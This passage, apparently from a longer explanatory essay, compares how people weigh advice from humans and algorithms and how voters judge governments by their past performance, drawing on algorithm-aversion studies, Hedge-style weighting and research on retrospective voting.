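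She can also adjust the weights directly. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) describes a method that mixes estimated and equal weights in proportions that depend on the data. Here, a mixture of 44% estimated and 56% equal weights gives almost the same shares as the last column.

With the adjusted weights, no two advisers can outvote the other three, so the weighted vote gives the same answer as a simple majority on every question. With the raw weights, A and B together outvote the other three, as do A and C. If the raw percentages are exactly right, using the raw weights instead of a simple majority raises accuracy from 84.0% to 85.4%. If the adjusted estimates are right, it lowers accuracy from 83.8% to 82.5%. She loses little by giving everyone one vote for now. If the same percentages hold beyond about 85 checked answers, A and B should start to outvote the others when they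 agree.

Sixty answers are plenty when one adviser is far better than the rest. Suppose adviser A got 57 of the 60 right and four others got 36 each. A's true accuracy is then probably between 86% and 98%. If the others are right 60% of the time, A should get more weight than all four combined, even if A's accuracy is only 86%. Following A alone would give the right answer about 95% of the time, compared with 80% for a simple majority of all five.

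She should keep checking, though, because A's advantage may not last. If A is an AI system and a new version is right only 70% of the time, following it alone becomes slightly worse than following the simple majority, which would be right 72% of the time.

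## How do people update their trust in human and algorithmic advisers?

Most people weigh advice without calculating any weights. Psychologists have measured how they do it, usually by having them weigh one adviser at a time against their own opinion.

### How much weight people give to advice

In a judge–adviser experiment, the participant first makes an estimate alone, then hears an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The weight on advice measures how far she moves:

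weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, her adviser says 300, and she settles on 230. She has moved 30 of the 100 metres towards the advice, so she has given it a weight of 30%.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. *Seeking advice* describes egocentric discounting, or giving other people's opinions too little weight compared with one's own, as the most consistent finding about how people use advice. It notes that averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's usually works better.

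How much accuracy a learner loses by moving only 30% of the way toward an adviser's estimate depends on how good the adviser is. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates halves her squared error, and moving 30% of the way gives her most of that benefit, a 42% cut. If the adviser's typical error is half the size of hers, the best weight on the advice is 80%, which cuts her squared error by 80%, while a weight of 30% cuts it by only 49%. If the adviser's typical error is twice hers, the best weight is 20%, and any weight above 40% makes her estimates worse than her first guesses.

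The best weight in these examples varies from 20% to 80%, compared with only 32% to 48% in the meta-analysis. The descriptions in those experiments may not have suggested such large differences in skill. But someone whose trust varies over such a narrow range will rely too little on very good advisers and too much on very poor ones. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) finds that weighting by ability beats plain averaging in a sizeable range of cases, even when people misjudge the abilities somewhat.

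People also respond too little to the number of advisers. Yaniv (2012) reports that participants give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they hear two, four or eight of them. If the participant and the advisers are all equally accurate and err independently, the advisers' opinions should get 67%, 80% and 89% of the weight, respectively. A constant total would be right only if the advisers all made the same errors.

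Some discounting of advice may be sensible. Yaniv discusses one explanation, which is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants also have to live outside the laboratory, where too much trust can be dangerous. Suppose an adviser is normally as accurate as the learner, but one time in ten gives misleading advice with errors four times the usual size. If the learner can't tell when this happens, the best weight on the advice falls from 50% to 29%.

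### When one error outweighs several right answers

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants formed opinions of their advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, so an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

Bayes' rule can justify losing more trust in an adviser after an error than one gains after a right answer. Suppose good advisers are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%. Each right answer multiplies the odds that an adviser is good by 1.5, and each error divides them by 4, so an adviser needs four right answers to make up for one error.

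On hard questions, by contrast, a right answer should change trust more than an error does. If good advisers are right 40% of the time and poor ones 10%, a right answer multiplies the odds that an adviser is good by 4, while an error divides them by only 1.5. Dropping an adviser after one error is a mistake in this case, because even good advisers are usually wrong.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

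Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of a human's even though the algorithm performs better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm err causes this aversion, using five studies with 2,367 participants in total.

In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read facts about former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each one's later success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

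The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

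The model was better, with an average error of 22 percentiles compared with 27 for the participants. Its advantage was larger in a study of 1,036 people who forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. There the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average and the participants by 8.3. *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* recount the choices in these two studies from the original data:

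| What participants saw first | Chose the model (applicants) | Chose the model (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Only their own results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Only the model's results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

People trusted the model less after watching it forecast, even when they could compare its forecasts with their own. In the airline study, 230 of the 255 people who saw both records watched the model do better, yet only 106 chose it. Seeing their own errors didn't make people less likely to choose their own forecasts.

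Pride in their own forecasts does not fully explain why people avoided the model. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, and those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it.

In the study of business school applicants, people also guessed how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. The last column follows from the average bonus that each method would have earned:

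| Forecaster | Guess after seeing nothing | Guess after seeing only the model | Guess after seeing both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 47% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| Participant | 37% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

People who watched the model forecast were right to lower their opinion of it, and should have lowered it further, but they mistakenly kept an even more inflated opinion of themselves. Beliefs about accuracy can't fully explain their choices, though. People who had seen both records rated the model slightly above themselves on average, yet 77% still chose their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

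Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers often avoid algorithmic advice because they wrongly assume that algorithms can't learn. To counter this, they propose emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn. Choosing a person with a worse record could be justified if people improved with practice, but participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' second study hardly did. Their average error was 29.1 percentiles during 15 practice rounds with feedback and 28.6 afterwards.

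### Preferring an algorithm without a track record

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference when people had no track record to judge by. They gave participants identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some participants read that it was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was a simple average.

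| Task | Weight on advice "from people" | Weight on advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 30% | 45% |
| Next week's rank of a song in the charts | 21% | 37% |
| How attractive one person would find another | 26% | 38% |

Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm 14 percentage points less weight, but people gave it about 12 points more.

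Even these participants gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. They gave the person's advice a weight of 24%, when 50% would have been best, and the algorithm's advice 34%, when they should have adopted its estimate almost entirely.

### Why the experiments disagree

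The two sets of results are consistent once we separate people who have seen the algorithm err from people who haven't. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone a track record, and 66% of participants chose the algorithm over their own forecast. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, 65% and 54% of those who had seen no track record chose the model, and the aversion appeared after people had watched the model perform. Seeing an algorithm err doesn't always produce aversion, however. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an "expert system" to a human after seeing the system err.

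People's willingness to choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In a study by Logg and colleagues, 66% of participants chose the algorithm's forecast over their own, while 88% of a second group chose it over another participant's. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but people trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. This explains differences in how many people choose an algorithm, but not why they are less likely to choose it after seeing it err, since Dietvorst and colleagues also found that effect when the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

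The kind of task has a less consistent effect. Earlier studies found that people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, but Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even for romantic attraction. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divided about equally between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

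Information about past performance also affects whether patients prefer a human provider or an AI system. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data from which Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge had concluded that patients always prefer the human. They found that patients preferred the human only when both had the same past performance, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. People may find it easier to accept a summary that compares two records than to watch a series of errors and do the comparison themselves.

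Expertise can make people less willing to take advice, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals in US national security, most of whom worked for the government. The professionals gave little weight to either kind of advice. When the advice came from an "algorithm", their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This result is based on three forecasts, so it doesn't show that experts generally lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms.

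### Letting people adjust the forecast

Giving people a little control over an algorithm's output can make them much more likely to use it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people forecast school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They all read that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

| Rule for using the model | Chose the model |
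|---|---|
| Accept all 20 forecasts unchanged | 32% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Replace up to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |

A fourth group saw every model forecast and could use it as they liked. All three groups with some freedom made smaller errors than the group that had to accept or reject the model entirely. People's changes often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but here the benefit of more people using the model outweighed the harm.

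Participants adjusted the model's forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles ended up 4.7 percentiles away from the model on average, and those who could adjust without limit ended up 8.2 away. People who forecast without seeing the model were 18.7 away from it, so the two groups gave the model's advice weights of roughly 75% and 56%.

In a later study in the same paper, people who could adjust the model kept their confidence in it after seeing it err, and were more willing to continue using it. How much people could adjust the model made little difference to how many chose it, but limiting the adjustments led to better forecasts in the long run.

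### Trusting an algorithm too much

Over-reliance means following advice when the learner would have done better without it. Labelling advice as coming from an "algorithm" can encourage this, because the label doesn't indicate how good the advice is. In Logg and colleagues' study of professionals, one task was to estimate the chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016. The advice was 12%, but sanctions followed on 29 December. Someone who started at 50% and moved halfway towards the advice would have ended at 31%, nearly doubling her squared error.

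People can also expect far too much of an adviser before they see any results. In the airline study, participants who had not seen a track record thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected people to get 17 right, and people got about 2. Dietvorst and colleagues predict that people will use algorithms much more readily when they can't see the errors, so inflated trust can last where nobody checks the answers.

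Trusting an adviser more or less won't fix a learner's errors if she can't tell when the advice is good. Suppose an AI adviser is right on 95% of one set of 500 questions and 55% of another 500, while the learner is right on 75% of both sets. She makes about 250 errors whether she follows the AI always, never, or on a random half of the questions. If she follows it only on the first set, she makes about 150, so keeping a separate record for each kind of question would help her avoid about 100 errors.

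The algorithms that Dietvorst and Logg tested were statistical models and averages of people's guesses. Language models can also generate arguments for their answers, and training may make those answers agreeable, so a user can become more confident in a model without any evidence that it is more accurate.

### The same penalty for every adviser

A learner can treat her own first answer as one more adviser and run Hedge on the whole pool. Hedge then reduces an adviser's weight by the same fraction for an error of a given size, whether the adviser is her own judgement, another person or an algorithm.

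If Hedge started with equal weights for the model and the participant and were run on the average practice records from Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, it would then follow the model with a probability of 58% in the applicant task and 64% in the airline task. This assumes that the largest possible error counts as a loss of 1 and that the learning rate suits the short series. The shifts from 50% are small because 10 or 15 rounds provide little evidence. Participants moved in the wrong direction in both tasks, away from the model, and much further than Hedge in the applicant task. In that task, 65% of those who had seen neither record chose the model, compared with 23% of those who had seen both. In the airline task, the shares were 54% and 42%.

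The studies ended too early to show whether people would have come back to the model after 100 rounds. Outside the laboratory, people who stop using an algorithm usually stop seeing its results, so they might never get the evidence that could bring them back.

Starting with little trust in algorithms does much less lasting harm than judging their errors more harshly. Suppose the learner errs on 30% of questions and an AI adviser on 20%, independently. She uses Hedge to choose between her own answers and the AI's, with a learning rate of 0.075:

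| How she treats the AI | Extra errors in 1,000 questions | Extra errors in 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal starting weight, equal penalties | about 10 | about 10 |
| One-tenth of the starting weight, equal penalties | about 33 | about 33 |
| Equal starting weight, double penalty for the AI | about 88 | about 988 |

If she gives the AI a low starting weight, she takes longer to trust it, but then she follows it. If she doubles the penalty for its errors, its 20% error rate counts as 40%, so she comes to rely on herself and never stops making extra errors. In the airline study, people's errors were about 1.9 times as large as the model's, so doubling the model's penalty would have been just enough to make it look worse than people.

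A sharp loss of trust can still be reasonable if the learner has different expectations of people and machines. Suppose she thinks a new AI system has an 80% chance of being sound and right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance of having a serious fault and being right half the time. She expects it to be right 86% of the time. A single error lowers this to 63%. If a doctor has been right in 86 of 100 past cases, one more error lowers her estimate only to 85%, because she already knows the doctor well.

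Given the same beliefs, she should also regain trust in the AI quickly, because five right answers in a row after the error would raise its expected accuracy to 91%. If she lowers her trust after an error but doesn't raise it after such a run, she is applying a double standard.

An error can also reveal a flaw that other advisers share. If an AI system misreads a certain kind of contract, other products built on the same model will probably misread it too, so the learner has reason to trust all of them less on such contracts. One lawyer's mistake is much weaker evidence about other lawyers. Hedge would not lower a product's weight until that product made a recorded error of its own. The learner can lower her trust sooner, but she should do so only for the kind of question the flaw affects. If the system is still the best adviser on tax, its errors on contracts are no reason to stop asking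 it about tax.

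## Can voters learn whom to entrust with power from past performance?

Retrospective voting means rewarding or punishing incumbents at the polls for how things went under them. The political scientists V. O. Key (1966) and Morris Fiorina (1981) saw it as a way for people to choose sensibly without knowing much about policy. A voter can notice that she has lost her job without understanding interest rates. Key thought that voters who used such simple measures could act as "rational gods of vengeance and of reward" (quoted in *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, 2025).

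Instead of judging politicians by their records, which describe what has already happened, voters can choose between their promises. Przeworski, Stokes and Manin (1999) call this the mandate view in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*. It works only if politicians keep their promises and if keeping them still serves the voters once conditions have changed.

### Sanctioning and selecting

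Voting based on past performance can make officials behave better because they want to stay in office (sanctioning), and it can replace worse officials with better ones (selecting).

Robert Barro (1973) and John Ferejohn (1986) began the formal study of sanctioning. Suppose another term is worth 10 to an official, avoiding hard work is worth 2, and voters re-elect him only after a good result. If hard work raises the chance of a good result from 50% to 90%, he gains 40% of 10, or 4, by working. That is more than 2, so he works. If results are mostly luck and hard work adds only 10 percentage points, he gains only 1 by working, so he shirks.

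Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, drew attention to how voters can use elections to select good politicians. Suppose 10% of politicians always work hard and have a bad term one time in ten, while the rest shirk and have a bad term half the time. Voters who dismiss any politician after one bad term will keep a hard worker for ten terms on average and a shirker for two. Hard workers then hold office 36% of the time, although they make up 10% of the candidates.

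Only selection resembles Hedge. Hedge lowers an adviser's weight so that the adviser has less influence, and its guarantee doesn't depend on advisers trying harder as a result. If all politicians were exactly alike, voters would have nothing to learn about them, but the threat of dismissal could still make politicians work.

Choosing the better official can conflict with disciplining officials. Suppose a drought ruins an incumbent's term, but he is still more capable than his challenger. Voters who want the better official should keep him, but they may have to dismiss him to maintain discipline, because officials who expect voters to accept excuses have less reason to work. The threat of dismissal also fails in a last term. Przeworski and colleagues point out that if voters expect an official to shirk in his last permitted term, they won't elect him to it. He then has no reason to behave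 in the term before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term, unless he cares about what voters think of him when he leaves.

Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, ask where the two mechanisms lead in the long run. In their model, some politicians always work and the others are opportunists who like office but dislike effort. Each voter sees the incumbent's past results and either keeps him or draws a new politician from the pool. The answer depends on whether effort is cheap, results reveal effort clearly and politicians are patient:

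- If these conditions are favourable enough, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. But there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. Voters there sometimes dismiss an incumbent with a good reputation, because they expect an opportunist with that reputation to shirk more than a new one would.
- If they are too unfavourable for that, voters can never fully discipline opportunists. Every equilibrium then ends with a politician of the good type who stays in office for good, because opportunists eventually ruin their reputations.

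So selection is certain to succeed only where sanctioning cannot fully work. Even there, success may take a long time, and the model assumes that politicians never retire or change character.

Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos study the best way to motivate politicians over a career. First-term politicians should be among the easiest to remove, and good results should make their position safer. This protection rewards them for earlier effort, and their effort tends to decline while they have it. Hedge also protects an adviser with a long good record, but it does so because the record is evidence that the adviser is good.

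### What 20 elections can teach

We can treat each election as a round, each party as an adviser, and how badly the country was governed in the following term as a loss between 0 and 1. With two parties and 20 elections, an electorate that used Hedge could expect at most √(20 × ln 2 / 2), or about 2.6, more bad terms than under the better party. That is 0.13 per election.

That bound requires voters to learn how both parties would have governed in every term. The earlier formulas show what happens when conditions are less generous:

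| Conditions over 20 elections | Limit on regret | Limit per election |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can score both parties after every term | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| The same, but each score arrives one election late | 3.7 | 0.19 |
| The same as the first row, but the better party changes once | 7.3 | 0.36 |
| Voters can score only the party in office | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| Voters toss a coin at every election | 10 | 0.50 |

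Each row after the first changes one condition, but real elections combine all of these changes. Voters have only bandit feedback, since nobody sees how the losing party would have governed. The 7.4 is also calculated for voters who sometimes choose, at random, the party with the worse record to find out whether it has improved. A party that governed badly once and then stays in opposition for 30 years cannot show that it has changed, except perhaps in local government.

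Twenty elections at four-year intervals take 80 years, longer than most people's voting lives. Over that time, one party name covers several generations of politicians. The effects of a school reform or a pension law may also appear long after the government that passed it has left office.

Luck strongly affects a party's record when it has governed for only a few terms. Suppose parties A and B each govern for ten terms, and each term independently has a 30% chance of going badly under A and a 50% chance under B. B's record will still be at least as good as A's about 24% of the time. If both parties compete for the same voters and govern about equally well, their records are even less informative about which is better, but choosing the worse one also does less harm.

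Another difficulty is that voters do not share a single measure of loss. A tariff can make a government's term good for steelworkers and bad for car buyers, so two voters who score the government correctly may reach opposite verdicts.

### Judging a policy before its results arrive

Voters who must decide before a policy's results are known may judge the policy itself. Woon (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, tested a model in which doing so backfires.

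Suppose voters think there is a 60% chance that the economy needs a stimulus and a 40% chance that it needs austerity. The incumbent knows which one it needs. Seventy percent of politicians want what is best for voters, and the others want the opposite. If all politicians followed their own preferences, a voter who saw a stimulus would raise her estimate that the incumbent shares her goals from 70% to 78%. Seeing austerity would lower it to 61%. She should therefore re-elect him only if he chooses the stimulus.

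But an incumbent who cares most about staying in office will then choose the stimulus every time, which will be wrong in 40% of cases. Voters also can't learn anything about his goals from this choice, since both kinds of politician make it. Here voters would do better to give up the power to remove him, because politicians would then follow their own preferences and choose the wrong policy in only 30% of cases. If fewer than 60% of politicians shared the voters' goals, giving up that power would lead to the wrong policy more often.

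Voters in Woon's laboratory experiment re-elected politicians more often for choosing the popular policy. However, they also favoured incumbents in general, which weakened the incentive to pander, and most participants who played politicians ignored this incentive. About half of the voters were willing to give up the right to punish politicians. Woon cautions against drawing conclusions about professional politicians, who may respond to electoral incentives more readily than people in a laboratory.

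This kind of reaction makes it hard to tell whether more competent voters get better government. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* that politicians change their policies when voters become better informed or more rational. The new policies may be worse, or may reveal less about which politicians are good. Advisers in Hedge can also react to the learner, but the learner's regret bound still holds. Voters have no such bound on the quality of the policies politicians offer them.

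### Rewarding relief but not preparation

Natural disasters let researchers separate bad luck from the government's response to it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in 3,141 US counties. They accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election. They also separated spending on relief from spending on preparedness. Relief was mostly direct payments to people such as farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness included flood protection and training for firefighters.

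Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. A president who moved $100 million from relief to preparedness could therefore lose votes while preventing about $1.5 billion of damage. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* reports that relief spending rose thirteenfold after 1988 while preparedness spending stayed flat.

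Healy and Malhotra offer several explanations. People may prefer receiving money themselves to shared protection, may never hear of the protection, or may care little about the future. The benefits may come after the president has left office. Finally, voters can't observe the damage that would have occurred without the spending. This is the bandit feedback problem again, because a family whose house stays dry doesn't know whether the levee saved it.

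The study doesn't settle how much voters value preparedness. Governments may send relief to places where they expect it to win votes, which makes relief's effect on votes harder to isolate. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found more support for preparedness than legislators expect, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Both findings could be right, since people may favour preparedness when asked about it in a survey but not know, on election day, which government provided it.

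### Can it be rational to punish a government after a flood?

A flood can reveal how capable a mayor is, even though the mayor didn't cause it. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, which studies incumbent mayors, describes a disaster as a rare and clear signal about a leader's abilities.

Suppose 60% of incumbent mayors are capable, compared with 50% of challengers, because incumbents have already won once. A capable mayor handles a flood well 80% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. Without a flood, voters have no reason to replace anyone. After a flood, a mayor who handled it well has a 75% chance of being capable, and one who handled it badly has a 33% chance. Voters should therefore replace the 36% of incumbents who handled it badly, since a challenger has a 50% chance of being capable.

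Many mayors would then lose their jobs after floods even though every voter reasoned correctly. Finding that incumbents lose votes after disasters therefore doesn't show that voters blame them for the weather. Researchers who want to show irrational punishment need an event that reveals nothing about the government.

### Sharks and football

In *Blind Retrospection* (2004), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks. The shark attacks were off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, a few months before Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election. Achen and Bartels compared how Wilson's vote had changed since 1912 in the state's beach counties and in its other counties. According to Salon (2022), they estimated that the attacks reduced his vote by more than 3 percentage points in the affected counties and by about half a point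 across New Jersey. Bunk, a history website, reports that they estimated a loss of about ten points in the beach communities themselves.

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected data on every fatal shark attack in US history and county results for all presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found no systematic effect of the attacks on votes. In New Jersey, the estimated effect shrank under other reasonable statistical models. Some of the ten-point loss came from errors in accounting for changes to town borders, and the pattern did not hold in the other beach counties.

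Fowler and Hall also ran placebo tests, repeating the comparison for elections without shark attacks, and found that differences as large as the one in 1916 were common. Neighbouring coastal counties tend to swing together for many reasons, so, like correlated advisers, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. Achen and Bartels had put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 1%. Fowler and Hall's corrected figure, quoted in Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*, is about 32%.

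Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that Fowler and Hall had misread them. They said they had never claimed that shark attacks generally affect presidential elections, so data on 97 attacks had no real bearing on their argument. Their original claim, they said, was that voters punish a government when they can somehow hold it responsible for a misfortune or for failing to relieve it. This claim is narrower and harder to refute, but it leaves the shark example resting on one election in one state. There was a 32% chance of seeing the same difference in a year without shark attacks, so the example is weak evidence for any claim about voters.

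College football seemed to provide a cleaner test. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010) found that incumbents gained votes when the local college team won shortly before an election. In 2015, Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes looked for other patterns that should appear if the effect were real. According to the news report *Study: Football doesn't affect voting patterns after all* (2015), they found that professional football had no local effect. The college effect was no stronger in counties with the keenest fans, or when the incumbent was running again rather than leaving the seat open. Malhotra replied that these tests showed only that the effect doesn't occur in every circumstance.

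Using new data, Fowler and Montagnes concluded in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* that the first result was probably a false positive. In *How should we think about replicating observational studies?*, defenders of that result agreed that the evidence was now weaker than earlier research suggested, but objected to the choice of tests and to which years counted as new. If the effect exists, it is small. Good Authority estimates that a single game shifts no more than 0.2% of the vote in any one state.

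If researchers can choose among hundreds of irrelevant events, some will match election results by luck, just as some advisers in a very large pool will have good track records by luck.

### The last year of a term

Voters who judge a president on the economy could look at growth over the whole term, but Healy and Lenz (2014) show that growth in the first three years hardly affects US presidential elections.

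Voters who judge a government only by its final year in office waste much of the evidence. Suppose annual growth averages 3% under a good government and 2% under a poor one, and luck makes it vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A voter who looks only at the final year, and calls the government good if growth exceeded 2.5%, will be right 60% of the time. Averaging four independent years raises this to 69%. Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, says that judging by election-year growth, as voters usually do, amounts in large part to picking a president by tossing a coin.

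Voters don't seem to want to give the election year extra weight. Healy and Lenz, in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that people intend to judge a president on total economic growth but use election-year growth because it is easier to find. People who were given the total stopped giving the last year extra weight.

This kind of shortcut is easy to exploit. In 1971 and 1972, President Richard Nixon pressed the head of the US central bank to stimulate the economy before the election. He won in a landslide, and high inflation followed.

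Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, looked for similar mistakes in games where they controlled everything that participants knew. Around 4,000 people assessed fictional politicians whose performance affected what the participants earned. Three experiments found three mistakes:

- Participants gave recent results too much weight when they knew that an election was near.
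- They let an unrelated lottery, which had changed their own winnings, affect their verdict on the politician.
- Rhetoric could persuade them to concentrate on recent results.

The second result is better evidence than the shark and football studies that irrelevant luck can influence judgement, because the experimenters created the luck themselves. It doesn't show how large the effect is in an election, where people have months to think and many other reasons for their vote.

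Later evidence is more favorable to voters. Hart and Matthews (2023) argue that earlier experiments didn't let people fully take in and judge a stream of results. They ran eleven experiments that did. Participants still gave recent results too much weight, but there was little support for "blind" punishment. *More Misinformed than Myopic*, based on a survey before the 2012 presidential election, found that people were no more accurate about the recent economy than about the whole term. Asking them to use one period or the other had no consistent effect on their choice.

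If people are also wrong about the last year, publishing a four-year total will help only those who see and believe it. The recency bias appears in enough different study designs to be credible, but there is much less evidence that voters punish governments for wholly irrelevant events.

### Who keeps the score?

Hedge is given the losses, and everyone agrees on them. Voters have to find out for themselves how the government did, and most have little reason to spend time on it. Przeworski and colleagues give the example of a sugar subsidy that costs each American $5.75 a year and brings the sugar industry $1.5 billion. Learning about the policy costs a voter more than $5.75, so she sensibly ignores it, while the industry follows it closely.

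The scores voters give may also depend on whom they already trust. Surveys find that people who think prices have risen a lot tend to disapprove of the government. Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg (2025), in *Inflation and Incumbent Support*, point out that people who already oppose a government could also be more likely to report higher price rises. They used an experiment during the 2024 US presidential election to separate the two effects. In Hedge, this bias would be like making an adviser's next loss depend on its current weight. Supporters would record fewer failures than opponents from the same events, and both would grow more certain of their views.

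Published statistics can limit how far such scores diverge between voters. *Update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025) suggests that economic figures in the news once gave voters a common starting point, which they adjusted for their own experience. Scores can diverge more easily when voters no longer share that starting point.

The problem is worse when the government controls the figures. In another example from Przeworski and colleagues, a government seeking re-election hides that the treasury is empty, and its successor finds out only on taking office. The new government must then break its promises and ask voters to believe an excuse they can't check.

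By the earlier formula for false records, each falsified score can add 2 to the limit on true regret. If a government falsifies the scores of 5 terms out of 20, the limit under full feedback rises from 2.6 to 12.6, which is worse than the 10 that voters could guarantee by tossing a coin. Like Hedge, voters depend on correct scores, so independent statistics offices, auditors and newspapers matter to them.

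### The power to take trust back

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that elections were valuable even if voters were poor judges. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), he rejects the definition of democracy as "the rule of the people" and argues for a two-party system. He thought the old question of who should rule was the wrong one to stress, and cared instead about whether people could remove a government without bloodshed. This view fits his account of science, in which people try out ideas and discard those that fail, as China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies* explains.

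Being able to remove a government has some value even if voters learn nothing from its record. If a coin toss decided each election, a bad government would last two terms on average, while a government that nobody can remove may last for decades. But a good government would be removed just as quickly. Popper's argument therefore supports elections as a limit on how long a mistake can last, but voters need to learn something from the record to make the next government better than the last.

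The limit depends on the next election taking place. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* asks what happens if people who believe in democracy lose power to people who don't. A related problem, which Popper called the "paradox of democracy", is that a democracy can vote itself out of existence, as when the German parliament handed its power to Hitler's cabinet in 1933.

A learner who lowers an adviser's weight can act on her new opinion in the next round, and the adviser can't stop her. Voters can act on theirs only if someone counts the votes honestly and the loser leaves office. Suppose a bad party wins the first of 20 elections. If voters can replace it with a good one at the next election, they lose one term. If it abolishes elections, they lose all 20 terms, even if they have learned how bad it is. Its win is then the kind of trap that no method can guarantee to avoid.

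A party's record in government gives little warning that it would refuse to leave office. Such a party can build good roads and keep inflation low for years, and voters find out whether it will accept defeat only when it loses. Even 20 defeats that all ended in a peaceful handover would rule out only a refusal rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Voters can increase their trust in a party after each good term while still refusing it control over the courts, the election count or the public broadcaster. Wrongly trusting it with another term leads to at most one bad term, which voters can end at the next election, but wrongly giving it that control may leave them without a next election.
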